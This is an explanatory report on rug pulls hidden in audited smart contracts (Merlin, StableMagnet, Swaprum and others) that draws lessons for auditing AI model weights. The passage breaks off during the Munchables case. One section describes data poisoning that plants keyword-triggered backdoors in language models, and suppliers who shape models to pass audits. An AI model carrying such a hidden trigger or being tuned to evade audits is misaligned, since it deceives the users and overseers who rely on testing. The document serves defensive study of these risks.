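# Hidden malicious logic in audited smart contracts, and what it suggests for auditing model weights

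## Smart contracts, audits and model weights

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common. It holds and moves assets according to its code. On Ethereum, the best-known network for such programs, anyone can look up a contract and send it a transaction. People use smart contracts to issue tokens, lend money and run exchanges without a bank in the middle, so the safety of a user's assets depends largely on what the code does. Few users can judge this themselves, so many rely on an audit, a paid, time-limited review in which an outside firm examines specified files and reports its findings.

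Some developers have planted code for stealing users' money in smart contracts that auditors then approved, or added such code after the audit. Theft of users' funds by a project's own developers is called a rug pull. Buyers of artificial intelligence models have a similar worry, that whoever trained a model may have planted behaviour that ordinary testing does not reveal. They receive the model as weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does.

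### From source code to deployed code

Developers usually write Ethereum contracts in Solidity, a programming language that a trained person can read. A compiler turns this source code into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the network runs, and a transaction places the bytecode at an address on the chain. Anyone can fetch the bytecode from that address, but it is hard to read. Sourcify's *What is source code verification?* explains that nobody can recover the original source from it, because compilation discards the information needed to do so.

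Projects therefore publish their source code, and users need to know whether it really produced the program that is running. Source verification checks this. According to the ethereum.org guide *Verifying smart contracts*, the verifier compiles the published files with the developer's settings and compares the result with the deployed bytecode. The same files and settings always give the same bytecode, so a difference means that the published source is not the source of the running program. An ordinary "match" does not cover comments and variable names, because they do not affect the instructions, so a developer can publish a version with misleading ones and still pass. An "exact match" also compares a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if a single byte of a source file changes. Matches without the hash have been more common. Both kinds of match show only that the published code compiles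 to the running program, so a contract written to rob its users can pass.

### Powers that honest projects keep

Many contracts contain privileged functions, which only chosen accounts can call. Honest projects have good uses for them. Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, publishes a list of the roles in its token contract and says that it controls all of them. Minters create new tokens, each up to an allowance that shrinks as they issue, which limits the damage if a thief takes over one minter's account. A rescuer can withdraw other tokens stuck in the contract. A pauser can stop all transfers if a serious bug turns up, and an admin can replace the code.

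A dishonest version need not look very different. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CRPWarner*, a study of rug pulls and a tool for spotting them, describe the "hidden mint function", with which developers can create any number of tokens for any address. They then sell the new tokens and leave with the valuable assets that other people had put into the trading pool. Circle's minters create tokens too. Only the limits, the disclosure and the character of whoever holds the key separate the two. (Developers can also rob users with no malicious function at all, for instance by dumping their own holdings on the market, and an audit of the code has little to offer against that.)

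The broadest power is the power to upgrade a contract. Code at an Ethereum address cannot change, so many projects use an upgradeable contract, which splits the work between two contracts so that developers can fix faults. According to the ethereum.org guide *Upgrading smart contracts*, users deal with a proxy, which stores the funds and balances along with the address of a second contract that contains the logic. When a user calls the proxy, it runs the logic contract's code on the proxy's stored data. To upgrade, the developers point the proxy at a new logic contract. Users keep calling the same address and their balances stay in place, but different code now governs them. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025), a study of the security risks of upgradeable contracts, warns that the logic can change stealthily, which lets malicious actors introduce harmful code through an upgrade that looks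 legitimate.

One common safeguard is a timelock, a forced public delay between announcing a privileged change and carrying it out. OpenZeppelin's *Access Control*, the documentation for a widely used library of contract code, explains that permissions keep outsiders away from privileged functions but do nothing about "a misbehaving administrator". A delay gives users time to examine the change and withdraw their money. OpenZeppelin suggests that a few days may be enough for minting, and weeks or even months for an upgrade. The delay also holds up urgent repairs, which is one reason an honest project might choose not to use a timelock.

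### The anatomy of an audit

In early 2023, Consensys, a blockchain company with an auditing arm, carried out a fairly typical audit of Socket, a service that routes users' trades and transfers through other exchanges and through bridges, which move assets between blockchains. Two auditors spent 30 person-days on it over three weeks. The agreed audit scope, meaning the exact code to examine, was 27 files at one commit, which is a fixed and numbered state of the code. Each file was listed with its hash. The client switched to a newer commit after three days. The scope included three of the many outside services that Socket connected to.

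Next the auditors listed whom users of the system must trust, followed by their findings, each rated for severity. On Consensys's scale, critical issues are directly exploitable, major ones are vulnerabilities that may need special conditions to exploit, medium ones are objective problems that are not security vulnerabilities, and minor ones are matters of good practice. Socket had no critical findings, two major, three medium and eight minor. For nine of the 13 findings, the report records a remedy "as per the client team", and for the other four it prints the client's reply instead.

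One of those replies concerned a finding that Socket's owner could add arbitrary code for the main contract to run. This is a centralization finding, an auditor's warning that one party holds enough power to harm users. Consensys rated it medium, and the client answered "Noted" and promised tests and careful procedures for new code. Auditors generally call such a finding acknowledged rather than resolved, because the client has read the warning but the power remains. Quantstamp's *How to Read an Audit Report* similarly distinguishes between issues that clients fix, mitigate or merely acknowledge. Other reports list every issue as resolved, such as a review by OpenZeppelin (2025) with 22 issues.

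An audit produces no certificate. CertiK, another auditing firm, tells readers that there is "no pass or fail" and that audits do not guarantee protection against rug pulls. When people say that a contract "passed", they mean that it was released with an audit report. ChainSecurity's *StakeDAO* review notes that audits are time-boxed and cannot uncover every vulnerability. The disclaimer in the Socket report limits the review to the listed code, excludes the compiler, and gives no warranty about the people who run the business. The clients who pay for these reports are also the ones who agree to publication.

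Audit practice varies a good deal between firms, since no official standard exists. Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson (2026), in *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?*, coded 160 reports from 26 firms with large public archives. Of these reports, 90 percent stated their scope and 72 percent gave the status of each issue, but only 26 percent defined the severity levels and about 9 percent listed privileged roles. Just one had a section giving the code version. That count probably overstates the problem, because the coders worked from section headings and could have missed a commit number inside a scope section, which is where Consensys put it.

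Gaps of this kind cost money even when nobody is dishonest. Qasse and colleagues recount that Team Finance, a token-locking service, lost about $14.5 million in 2022 through a function its developers had added after the initial audit. At BetterBank in 2025, the auditors found the flaw, rated it low and supplied a patch, but the developers did not fully apply it before launch, and an attacker took roughly $5 million.

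### Mistake and malice

A mistake is a flaw that the developers did not want. Concealed malicious logic is code that someone adds on purpose to harm users, and its text or purpose is hidden from reviewers. The two can look identical. One minor finding at Socket was that some comments misdescribed the functions beneath them. A developer had copied a comment about storing a record onto a function that deletes it. The team corrected the comments, and there is no sign of anything but carelessness, but someone who hoped to mislead a reviewer might have written the same comments.

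The client's intent still affects what an audit can achieve. The client helps set the scope, supplies the documentation, explains what odd-looking code is for and reports back on repairs. These steps are meant to help the auditors find flaws, but a dishonest client can use them to hide one while appearing to cooperate.

Severity ratings have the same problem. Auditors commonly rate a flaw by how much harm it could do and how likely someone is to exploit it. Consensys discussed the owner's power at Socket mainly as a risk that a thief might take over the owner's account, and granted that this "may indeed be unlikely". Elsewhere in its report, Consensys noted that the owner could in some cases steal users' funds, and that users had to trust the team. But if the owner is the thief, the likelihood depends on the owner's character, which auditors can't estimate from the code.

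### Two kinds of concealment

Sometimes the auditor never sees the malicious code. The developers may keep it in a file outside the audit scope, add it after the review, or deploy different code from what they submitted. Narrow scopes are too common to be suspicious in themselves. Quantstamp reports that about half of its audits cover only the differences between two versions of a codebase.

In other cases the auditor can see the code but misjudges it, sometimes by misreading what it does. The Underhanded Solidity Contest, which the Solidity language project has run since 2017 to raise awareness of contract security, is based on this possibility. For the 2020 round, Solidity (2020) asked for upgrade mechanisms that appear to share control among many parties but secretly leave it with a single account. One entry relied on a known compiler bug, and the judges thought its code looked odd enough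 to arouse suspicion, though they had the advantage of knowing that every entry contained a trick.

An auditor can also read visible code correctly and excuse it. The auditor reports a function that can take users' money as a centralization finding, the client gives a business reason or simply acknowledges the finding, and the project launches. In 2023, users of the exchange Merlin lost their deposits through visible code that auditors had read.

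The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Comparing the deployed bytecode with the audited version can expose code that the auditor never saw, but it doesn't help when the audited version is itself malicious. A more suspicious reader may recognize malicious intent in visible code, but cannot catch code that is missing from the files. Upgradeable contracts combine both problems, since an auditor may see the upgrade function and excuse it, and the harmful code arrives months later. In the winners' announcement from Solidity (2020), the judges of the 2020 contest said of an entry named VampireSwap that "none of the audits matter" unless someone verifies every on-chain upgrade.

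### Weights, backdoors and triggers

A language model produces text by running its input through a very large calculation. The weights are the numbers in that calculation, and there may be billions of them. Training sets them by small adjustments over a huge body of text, and no programmer writes them by hand. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to fit it for a particular job. Many organisations fine-tune weights that someone else trained.

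A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to an input or condition the planter chose, called the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built models with harmless backdoors for research. The models wrote normally until a certain keyword appeared in the prompt, then produced gibberish, so a tester who never tried the keyword would have seen nothing unusual. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the work, published samples from a model with 13 billion weights. The model continued the opening of a software copyright notice with ordinary licence terms, but when the keyword was added to the same opening, it wrote a string of unrelated words and symbols from several languages.

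Buyers can seldom examine how a supplier made a model, though that would be the natural precaution. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, notes that organisations often take models from outside vendors or public repositories and can see little or nothing of the training data and process. The programme therefore concentrated on examining finished models.

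Publishing a model's weights does not show how it was trained. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the public documentation of 41 model releases against 24 items of information about training. The 27 releases that offered weights but little else scored 5.19 on average and 10 at most. Most of them stated how much data was used, but only five adequately described how it was acquired. None gave access to the training code or disclosed enough for an outsider to reproduce the data. The other 14 releases provided both, so secrecy is a supplier's choice rather than a technical necessity. Even when the training data is open, Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet it fully.

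A weight-level audit examines a model with access to its weights, whether or not the examiner also runs it. Sometimes the examiner can compare the model with a trusted reference model, often the base version from which the supplier started. The hardest opponent is an adaptive supplier, who knows the audit method and prepares the model to pass it. Contract auditors have had roughly this kind of client, and the losses are on public record. Reviews of code by possibly dishonest authors may therefore offer lessons for reviewing weights from possibly dishonest suppliers. Any such lesson is an inference from one field to another, and it has to allow for the fact that an auditor can read a contract line by line but can't read weights that way.

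## Malicious code in the files that auditors read

Merlin was a decentralized exchange, a set of smart contracts through which people trade tokens without a broker. It ran on zkSync, a network that reduces fees by processing transactions outside Ethereum before settling them there. In April 2023, its team was selling a new token in a three-day public sale, and users were depositing assets in its pools. The team advertised an audit by CertiK, whose website, according to CoinDesk (2023), summarized the result as "No Critical Findings". On 26 April, twelve days after CertiK published its report, insiders emptied the pools using a power written into the audited code.

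### Two lines in Merlin's pool contract

An exchange of this kind keeps a separate pool for each pair of tokens. Some users deposit both tokens in the pool, and others pay a small fee to trade one token for the other through it. At Merlin, a contract called the factory created each pool as a copy of a contract named MerlinSwapPair. The factory also had a role called feeTo. In exchanges of this design, the account in that role ordinarily collects a share of the trading fees.

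The theft depended on allowances, which people routinely grant to exchanges when they trade tokens. An allowance lets another account take up to a stated amount of the holder's tokens at any time without asking again. CertiK's *Initialization Oversight*, a later analysis of the theft, explains that each Merlin pool, when created, gave the feeTo account the maximum allowance for both its tokens. Whoever controlled that account could withdraw everything in every pool. The thieves took 435 WETH (ether in the form of a token) and 811,000 USDC. Most press reports put the total loss at about $1.82 million, which is more than those two sums combined and may include money from the public sale.

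The permission took two lines of code. According to The Block's *zkSync DEX Merlin reportedly hacked for $1.82 million immediately after code audit* (2023), another zkSync exchange, eZKalibur, pointed them out. The lines set the allowance to the largest number the variable can hold, which is the usual way to write "unlimited" in Solidity. They were undisguised and far less subtle than the winning entries in the Underhanded Solidity Contest.

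Merlin's developers built most of the exchange by forking, or copying and altering, the code of an existing exchange called Camelot, and they gave themselves administrative privileges in the process, according to The Block's *Crypto security firm vows refunds for victims of Merlin DEX scam* (2023). Andy Zhou, the head of the security firm BlockSec, said in DL News' *Merlin’s $1.8m heist highlights role of code auditor CertiK* that he had never seen such a feature in a typical decentralized exchange. An auditor who compared Merlin's code with Camelot's would therefore have had a short list of changes to check, including this unusual one. The Cryptonomist argues that such a comparison would have been enough to find the flaw. eZKalibur had also forked part of Camelot's code, which may be why it found the lines quickly.

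### How CertiK explained the theft

In its first statement, on the day of the theft, CertiK pointed to a possible problem with private keys, the secrets that control accounts on a blockchain. That would mean someone had misused or stolen a key and the code was not to blame. CertiK added that audits cannot prevent such problems. It told reporters that private key privileges were "outside the scope of a smart contract audit", according to International Business Times' *Certik Denies Responsibility, Issues Statement After Drawing Flak For MerlinDEX Rug Pull*. CryptoSlate's *CertiK says it highlighted ‘centralization risks’ in Merlin DEX audit* reports that CertiK also said it had warned of centralization risk in its report, under the heading "Decentralization Efforts".

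Within about a day, CertiK and other analysts had concluded that the theft was a rug pull. Merlin's remaining team agreed. It blamed several of its own back-end developers, published their GitHub accounts and asked the Serbian authorities to help, according to ForkLog's *Merlin DEX and CertiK pledge $2m restitution to victims of the hack* (2023). CertiK first treated the theft as the work of a single rogue developer and worked with the rest of the team to limit the losses. It abandoned this approach after two core members repeatedly refused to verify their identities. In an update, CertiK called the theft "an internal rugpull, not an external exploit" and said that insiders had abused the privileges of the owner's wallet. By then it had helped to freeze $160,000 of the stolen money.

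CertiK maintained that its auditors had found the problem, but it also admitted that they had not explained it clearly enough. On 4 May it wrote that it had reported the centralization risks but "didn't make the impact of these findings as clear as they needed to be", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *CertiK freezes $160k from stolen Merlin DEX funds*.

CertiK goes further in *Initialization Oversight*, where it locates the vulnerability in the initialization of the pool contract, describes the unlimited allowances and states that the vulnerability was in its audit scope. "Oversight" is an odd word for the means of a rug pull, since it suggests a mistake. The concession about scope is still the best evidence that Merlin belongs among the cases of visible malicious code, because CertiK had strong reason to say the vulnerability was out of scope and in the first days had come close to saying so.

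These explanations are partly compatible. Emptying the pools required both code that allowed it and someone with the right key, and an outside thief with a stolen key would have used the same two lines as a dishonest developer. But the auditors could not control who held the keys, whereas they had the code for days. For the first week or so, CertiK publicly said much more about the keys than about the code.

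Merlin's team described the method differently, saying that a function allowing calls to all the exchange's pools was used "alongside hidden Front-End Contracts". If hidden contracts were essential to the theft, the auditors never saw part of the harmful code. However, the team also said it had submitted to CertiK all the contracts it intended to use, and it accused the auditors of a "clear oversight" about the owner's power over the pools. According to ForkLog, the team admitted that the back-end developers could have changed the code. The published analyses explain the loss without any hidden contract, because the allowance was enough to empty a pool.

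### What the audit report warned about

Hugh Brooks, CertiK's director of security operations, defended the audit by saying that the firm had "raised concerns about the level of centralised privileges". He told DL News that those concerns were in a report that anyone could read.

Rekt, a site where anonymous authors write about cryptocurrency thefts, quotes CertiK's advice to Merlin in *Merlin DEX*. CertiK advised Merlin to look after the privileged account's private key carefully "to avoid any potential risks of being hacked". It also recommended handing privileged roles to a decentralized mechanism, such as a multisignature wallet, which can act only when several key holders approve. CertiK was treating Merlin's developers as possible victims of a theft. DailyCoin's *CertiK Denies Responsibility for MerlinDEX Rug Pull* also notes that CertiK warned that centralization made a hack more likely,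 but did not highlight the risk that the developers would take the money.

Critics also complained that the warning was too general. Mikko Ohtamaa, who runs the trading protocol Trading Strategy, told DL News that CertiK had given "no warning about any master key" and had not mentioned that someone could take all the money in MerlinSwapPair. He argued that if the auditors had spotted this, they would have had to rate it critical or at least high. eZKalibur thought such a finding deserved at least a "major" rating. It told The Block that, without a timelock, the permission could let someone immediately drain all the funds on the exchange.

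The Block, however, says in its story on the refunds that CertiK did warn of the developers' privileged access to deposited funds. CertiK labels the flaw "Within the audit report" at the top of its later analysis, which could mean that the report covered it, but beneath the label CertiK claims only that the flaw was in scope. Brooks spoke of "owner-specific functions" in general, and the remarks that DL News published cite no passage about the allowance. Most likely, he and the critics were both right. CertiK warned that the owner had too much power but did not tell readers that the fee account could empty every pool on the exchange.

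CertiK then marked even the general warning as "Resolved". Rekt says this was because Merlin's team had promised to use a multisignature wallet. Halborn, another blockchain security firm, agrees that the finding was marked as resolved while the centralization remained. Rekt places the finding in the initial audit, but Halborn places it in the second. CertiK finished the second audit on 24 April, two days before the theft, so in either case it could have checked then whether Merlin had kept its promise.

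A multisignature wallet would have left the two lines in place but required more people to agree before anyone could use them. That might have been enough if the remaining team was telling the truth and only some members were thieves, but it would not have helped if every member was involved.

### Unnoticed, underrated, or recorded as fixed

When the harmful power is in the audited files, an audit can fail in three ways. The auditors may miss the power. They may notice it but underrate it, so that readers pass over the warning. Or they may record it as fixed while the client still holds it. All three seem to have happened in the Merlin case, though not all with the same piece of code.

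Probably nobody noticed the power that the two lines gave. It is hard to see why an auditor who understood that they gave an unlimited claim on every pool would leave this out of the report, though CertiK's auditors may have counted it under their general warning about centralization. Some critics thought the auditors had barely read the code. The Cryptonomist reported that one of Camelot's auditors said CertiK most likely had not looked at Merlin's contracts, because the flaw was so hard to miss. Ohtamaa alleged that CertiK relied on an automated tool and no human reader. Brooks called this "not correct at all" and said that CertiK had about 150 human auditors and that manual review was part of every audit.

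These criticisms sound stronger than they are because they were made after the theft, when people knew roughly where to look. An anonymous user claimed that ChatGPT could also find the two lines, but by then the lines were widely known. The auditors had to find them in an entire codebase without knowing that anything was there. The comparison with Camelot is a fairer criticism, because it required no knowledge of the theft.

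By contrast, CertiK noticed the owner's general power but underrated it, and more or less conceded this in its statement of 4 May. Like Consensys at Socket, it had concentrated on the risk that an outsider would obtain the owner's key. Zhou thought that auditors should change their threat model, meaning their assumptions about who might attack and how. He told DL News that they usually fail to ask "what if the protocol itself is malicious?" and that, in that case, they should look for backdoors. The month after Merlin, a theft at Swaprum drew a similar complaint. A critic told DL News that CertiK had highlighted centralization there without letting it affect the score.

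Marking the finding as resolved was a simpler error, and easier to avoid. An auditor may not be able to judge whether a developer is honest, but can tell a promise from a completed change. Once a contract is live, anyone can look up which account holds a role and whether that account is a multisignature wallet. Before launch there may be nothing to look up, which is a good reason to leave the finding open. If CertiK had recorded Merlin's promise as a promise, a reader who looked only at the status column would have known that the change was still outstanding.

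Correcting one of these errors would not have corrected the others. If the auditors had left the finding open, users would still have read a general warning about hackers. If the auditors had given it a higher severity rating, users would have learned that the owner was dangerously powerful, but not that the fee account could take their deposits directly. And if the auditors had found the two lines and described them in full, marking the finding "Resolved" could still have made the warning much less useful.

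### Chibi Finance: a visible power without a confirmed audit

Chibi Finance called itself a yield optimizer, a service that moves users' deposits in search of the best return. It ran on Arbitrum, another network built on top of Ethereum. On 27 June 2023, its team took more than $1 million of users' money. CertiK's *Chibi Finance Incident Analysis* traces the theft to a role called gov, the equivalent of an owner. The account in that role could call a function named panic(), which pauses a Chibi contract and withdraws its funds.

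The preparations began on 23 June, when an account created a new contract and registered Chibi's pools with it. That account had received its first funds from a wallet funded through Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where money comes from. Chibi kept promoting itself, and on 26 June it announced that CoinGecko, a site that tracks token prices, had listed it. The next day, the account that had deployed Chibi's contracts gave the new contract the gov role in each of them. The new contract then called panic() on each pool in turn. The thieves converted the proceeds into about 555 ether, moved it to Ethereum and put it into Tornado Cash. Chibi deleted its website and social media accounts.

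No auditor could have reviewed the new contract, which was four days old when it emptied the pools. But it only automated the withdrawals. Chibi's own contracts contained the powers to withdraw users' money and to give the gov role to someone else. Either power could have an innocent purpose. A service that places deposits with other projects may need to withdraw them quickly if one of those projects fails, and an honest team may need to transfer control to a new wallet. An auditor would have had to ask where the withdrawn money could go and what prevented the team from using both functions in quick succession.

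It is unknown whether any auditor asked this. Chibi claimed that the firm SolidProof had audited it. *Chibi Finance becomes 12th Arbitrum-based protocol to rug users in 2023* reports that CryptoSlate could not verify the claim because the website was gone, and that SolidProof did not respond to a request for comment. There may have been no audit, and without a report to compare with the code, the Chibi case cannot be classed as a failure to notice, a failure of rating or a false record of repair.

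CertiK, which Chibi had not named as its auditor, wrote that ordinary investors could not realistically be expected to find such centralization risks themselves, and that its own audits outlined them clearly. This conclusion favoured CertiK's business. The claim about investors is hard to dispute, but CertiK made the claim about its audits less than two months after admitting that its warnings about Merlin were not clear enough.

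### Arbix Finance and the question of which contract

Arbix Finance offered vaults, contracts that pool users' deposits and invest them, on the network now called BNB Chain. On 4 January 2022 the project drained about $10 million from the vaults and deleted its website and accounts. According to Rekt's *Arbix Finance*, CertiK had audited the project the previous November and marked all major or critical issues as resolved. (DL News puts the theft three months after the audit, which does not fit a November date.)

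On the day of the theft, CertiK warned that the contracts it had identified contained privileged functions, and that someone had minted about 4.5 million of the project's ARBX tokens and dumped them on the market (reproduced in Malwarebytes' *10m of funds goes missing*, 2022). CertiK then said that "the exploited contract was not in the audit scope" and that the project had put eight unlimited minting functions into a newly deployed token contract (reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto Firm Pulls the Rug from Under Investors with $10m Scam*).

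Even if CertiK's auditors never saw the minting functions, Arbix could still be a failure of reading or rating, because those functions account for very little of the money. Rekt found that the new tokens sold for only about $50,000, roughly 0.5% of the total. Nearly all the rest came from the vaults. According to Infosecurity Magazine's account of CertiK's findings, the people in charge of the deposit contract sent users' funds to unverified pools, and an unknown person then withdrew them.

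So the important contract is the one that let Arbix's operators send deposits wherever they liked. It is unclear whether CertiK meant this contract or the new token contract by "the exploited contract", because its explanation went on to discuss only minting. If the audited files included the power to redirect deposits, Arbix resembles Merlin, and the auditor either missed that power or accepted it. If they did not, CertiK's defence holds. Going by CertiK's statement, Arbix belongs with the cases of code from outside the audit scope, but the statement may not cover the contract behind the larger part of the loss.

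### How often auditors get it right

According to CoinMarketCap, CertiK argued after Merlin that auditors should not bear full responsibility for rogue developers. As part of its case, the firm said that many projects, large and small, have centralization findings in their audit reports and that the vast majority never rob their users. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who takes Merlin as typical of audited projects, but it doesn't show how often auditors catch malicious code when it is there.

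To estimate how often auditors expose malicious code, we would need to know how many audited projects contained it and in how many of those the auditors plainly described the danger. Reports of thefts cover only some of the failures. A developer whose trick is discovered during an audit may quietly delete it, abandon the project, or try a less careful firm, and none of these leaves a theft to report. Other developers may write a hidden power into the contract and never use it.

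Dividing the known failures by the number of audits does not help much either. The Cryptonomist put CertiK's clients at more than 3,843 in 2023, and only a small fraction of them had developers who are known to have robbed their users. But if most clients are honest, an auditor who never recognized malice would also have a small fraction of failures. CertiK's frequent appearance in these stories is also weak evidence that it is worse than its competitors, because a firm with thousands of clients will meet more thieves than a firm with fifty.

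Several of the sources also had an interest in the dispute. Halborn and BlockSec sell security services, eZKalibur was a rival exchange, and CertiK was defending its reputation. Their agreement about the two lines in Merlin's code therefore deserves more weight than their opinions about who was to blame.

CertiK's argument also implies that a centralization warning alone does little to help users decide which projects to avoid, if most projects that receive one turn out to be honest. Zhou's evidence suggests that ordinary exchanges did not give a fee account an unlimited allowance, so a finding that specifically identified Merlin's allowance would have distinguished it from the many honest projects with powerful owners.

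## Malicious code that entered outside the audited files

In June 2021, the developers of StableMagnet, an exchange for stablecoins (tokens meant to stay worth one dollar), took about $27 million from users. The harmful code was in a place that the auditors reportedly never checked, whereas the code given to Merlin's auditors included the two harmful lines.

StableMagnet, Compounder Finance and Swaprum were all rug pulls, in which the teams showed users an audit but had them run different code. In several later cases, an employee or a stranger deceived the team as well as the users. This difference affects who is to blame and the chance of recovering the money, but it matters less for identifying which check was left out.

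### StableMagnet: a library that nobody compared

StableMagnet ran on Binance Smart Chain (now BNB Chain). Its main contract used a library, a separately deployed contract whose functions other contracts can reuse. The main contract holds the library's address and runs whatever code is there as though it were its own. Honest developers often use libraries to avoid repeating code.

Users who wanted to inspect StableMagnet would have gone to a block explorer, a website that displays a blockchain's contracts and transactions and also carries out source verification. But neither BscScan, the explorer for this network, nor its Ethereum counterpart Etherscan checked the source of linked libraries, as Rekt's *StableMagnet* explains, citing the project reviewers at RugDoc. The developers published a harmless library and deployed a different one. The deployed version could empty the exchange's pools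 and use the allowances customers had granted to StableMagnet to take tokens straight from their wallets.

Halborn says that the auditors looked only at the project's GitHub repository and did not compare the library there with the deployed one. This claim may come from a single anonymous informant, who told Rekt that the audit firm, Techrate, had "audited the Github, but not the deployed contract". Rekt was openly hostile to Techrate, and Halborn gives no other source. The claim is still plausible, because an auditor who compared the two libraries would have found that they differed.

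That comparison was the missing check, and anyone could have made it. The deployed library had no verified source on the explorer, which might have prompted someone to try. But Rekt found that two other exchanges using the same code, Dopple and StableGaj, also had unverified libraries and were still operating. An unverified library therefore did not by itself show that a project was dishonest. RugDoc had written in its review that code this complex needed "a pro audit and bug testing", but even a good audit could not have met that need if it covered only the repository.

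A few hours before the theft on 23 June, an anonymous source told Rekt that StableMagnet was about to rob its users. Rekt could not confirm this and kept quiet, for fear of damaging an innocent project. The thieves then took $22.2 million from the main pool. The higher figure of $27 million is Rekt's total at the time it published, when the sum was still rising. The extra money probably came from users' wallets, because the library could reach them and more than 1,000 users at one point still had allowances in place.

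Police later found much of the money. In July 2021 Greater Manchester Police seized $22.25 million (just over £16 million) after intelligence led officers to USB sticks holding large amounts of ether, according to Oldham Chronicle's *Millions waiting to be claimed by rightful owners*. CoinDesk (2021) reports that police arrested a 23-year-old man and a 25-year-old woman for alleged fraud and money laundering, and released both under investigation. The police described the scheme as a savings and trading service on Binance Smart Chain, and the news account Wu Blockchain identified it as StableMagnet, according to ForkLog. The sum seized is very close to the $22.2 million first taken from the pool, but this may be chance, since the thieves had exchanged the stolen stablecoins for other assets and the price of ether kept changing. The Manc's *Over £4 million returned to victims of cryptocurrency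 scam* reports that police had returned more than £4 million to 23 verified victims and were still looking into 127 other claims.

### Compounder Finance: a day's notice that nobody used

Compounder Finance's developers made their switch in public, with 24 hours' notice, whereas StableMagnet's developers hid theirs. Compounder was a service on Ethereum that invested users' deposits, much as Chibi Finance later did. It kept the deposits in pools, and contracts called strategies determined how to invest the money in each pool. The team could replace a strategy, a reasonable power for such a service because the best investment changes. A timelock delayed each replacement by a day.

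The team created its token contracts on 10 November 2020. Solidity Finance, which audited the project, told CoinDesk that it had raised the timelocked contract with the developers as early as mid-November. After the audit, the developers deployed seven new strategies and submitted them to the timelock. After the 24-hour delay, they switched to the new strategies and withdrew the deposits. By the beginning of December, the money was gone and the team had deleted its website and Twitter account.

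A reader of the code could have spotted the difference between the new strategies and the audited ones. Rekt's *Compounder Finance* relies on a post-mortem by a developer at Stake Capital, who compared the two versions. In an honest strategy, the function for withdrawing tokens ran checks first, but the seven replacements lacked those checks. Compounder's developers could therefore take everything by using functions nominally meant for recovering stuck tokens. Rekt adds that the code behind the theft "was always present", which presumably refers to those recovery functions and the power to replace strategies. Neither did any harm while the audited strategies were in place.

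CoinDesk put the loss at $10.8 million and Rekt put it at $12.46 million, probably because CoinDesk missed a second wallet. CoinDesk counted about $5 million in the stablecoin dai, $750,000 in bitcoin tokens and $4.8 million in ether at an address linked to the thieves. Rekt lists two wallets that held the proceeds. One held nearly the same amounts of dai and bitcoin tokens that CoinDesk counted, and the other held a further 1.8 million dai, which is roughly the difference between the two totals.

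It seems that nobody read the seven contracts during the one-day timelock, when doing so could have helped. Solidity Finance called the timelock "public, though clearly unmonitored". As far as the published accounts show, the firm had not been hired to monitor the project after the audit, and the developers had no wish to draw attention to the change. Only the users were left to check, and one of them said he had lost $1 million. OpenZeppelin suggests a delay of weeks or months for an upgrade, and Rekt concluded that one day was too short for users to get their money out. A longer delay would have allowed more time to read the contracts, but it would not have ensured that anyone did.

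According to Rekt, Solidity Finance stated in its audit document that the timelock offered no protection. CoinDesk writes that only the developer team received the warning, but this seems to conflict with the firm's statement, which CoinDesk also quotes, that it raised the issue "in our audit report". Users who looked for the warning could probably have found it.

### Swaprum: thirteen days after the report

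Swaprum was an exchange on Arbitrum that also had a staking contract, where users locked up LP tokens for a reward. LP tokens are receipts for deposits in the exchange's pools. Whoever holds the receipt can claim the deposit, so the staking contract in effect held a large part of the exchange's money.

CertiK published its audit of Swaprum on 5 May 2023. On 18 May the project's owner upgraded the staking contract to a version CertiK had never seen. According to CertiK's *MasterChef Mischief*, the owner had rewritten an existing function to take the staked receipts and cash them in, and had added another that minted new Swaprum tokens to sell. The loss was about $3 million. Rekt's *Swaprum* reports that the team sent 1,620 ether to Tornado Cash and deleted its social media accounts, while its website still displayed CertiK's seal.

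Comparing the new logic contract with the audited one would have exposed both changes, but it is less clear that anyone had time to do it. Compounder's users had a day, but neither CertiK nor Rekt mentions a delay on upgrades at Swaprum. If there was none, the first public sign of the malicious version was the upgrade itself, and even a user watching closely could have done little except try to withdraw before the owner acted.

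### "Out of Audit Scope"

CertiK's conclusion about Swaprum is "Out of Audit Scope", which is correct about the malicious file. The owner installed that version on 18 May, so the auditors could not have read it on 5 May. Even Rekt, which seldom gives CertiK the benefit of the doubt, agrees that the audit did not include it.

But the power the owner needed to install that file was in the code that CertiK audited, and CertiK had described it. In a passage that Rekt quotes from the audit, the firm warned that an attacker who took over the owner's account "can change the implementation of the contract and drain tokens". This is almost exactly what happened, except that the owner did it. As at Merlin, the auditors identified the method of the theft but warned about the wrong culprit. Calling the theft out of scope gives them too little credit for what they found and excuses them too easily for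 how they framed it.

An upgrade can install any code, so no auditor can review in advance what an owner might do with that power. CertiK could hardly have refused to audit every upgradeable contract, since honest projects use them too. But it could have told readers, without guessing at the owner's character, that its findings about the staking contract would hold only until the owner replaced the code, and that the owner could do so without asking them. Solidity Finance came closer to this with Compounder, where it told readers that the timelock would not protect them.

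StableMagnet is a harder case for this argument because its developers did not have to replace anything. They deployed the malicious library at the start and relied on nobody comparing it with the published one. The repository described no power that would have alerted an auditor. But an auditor reading such a repository can still see that the main contract depends on a library whose address the developers will supply at deployment. The auditor therefore knows that a clean repository does not guarantee a clean exchange, and can either check the deployment later or state plainly that nobody has checked it.

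"Out of scope" can therefore mean two different things. Swaprum's auditors had examined the mechanism that let the owner change the code, but not the malicious code later added through it. That kind of gap calls for a clearer account of the owner's powers. At StableMagnet, the audited code was different from the code that was deployed, which calls for comparing the audited code with the code on the chain.

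### Munchables: a false balance beneath clean code

Comparing code would not have been enough at Munchables, a game on the Blast network in which players deposited ether. On 26 March 2024, a developer the team had hired withdrew $62.5 million. According to Rekt's *Munchables*, the code that paid him looked legitimate and properly checked that users withdrew no more than they had deposited.

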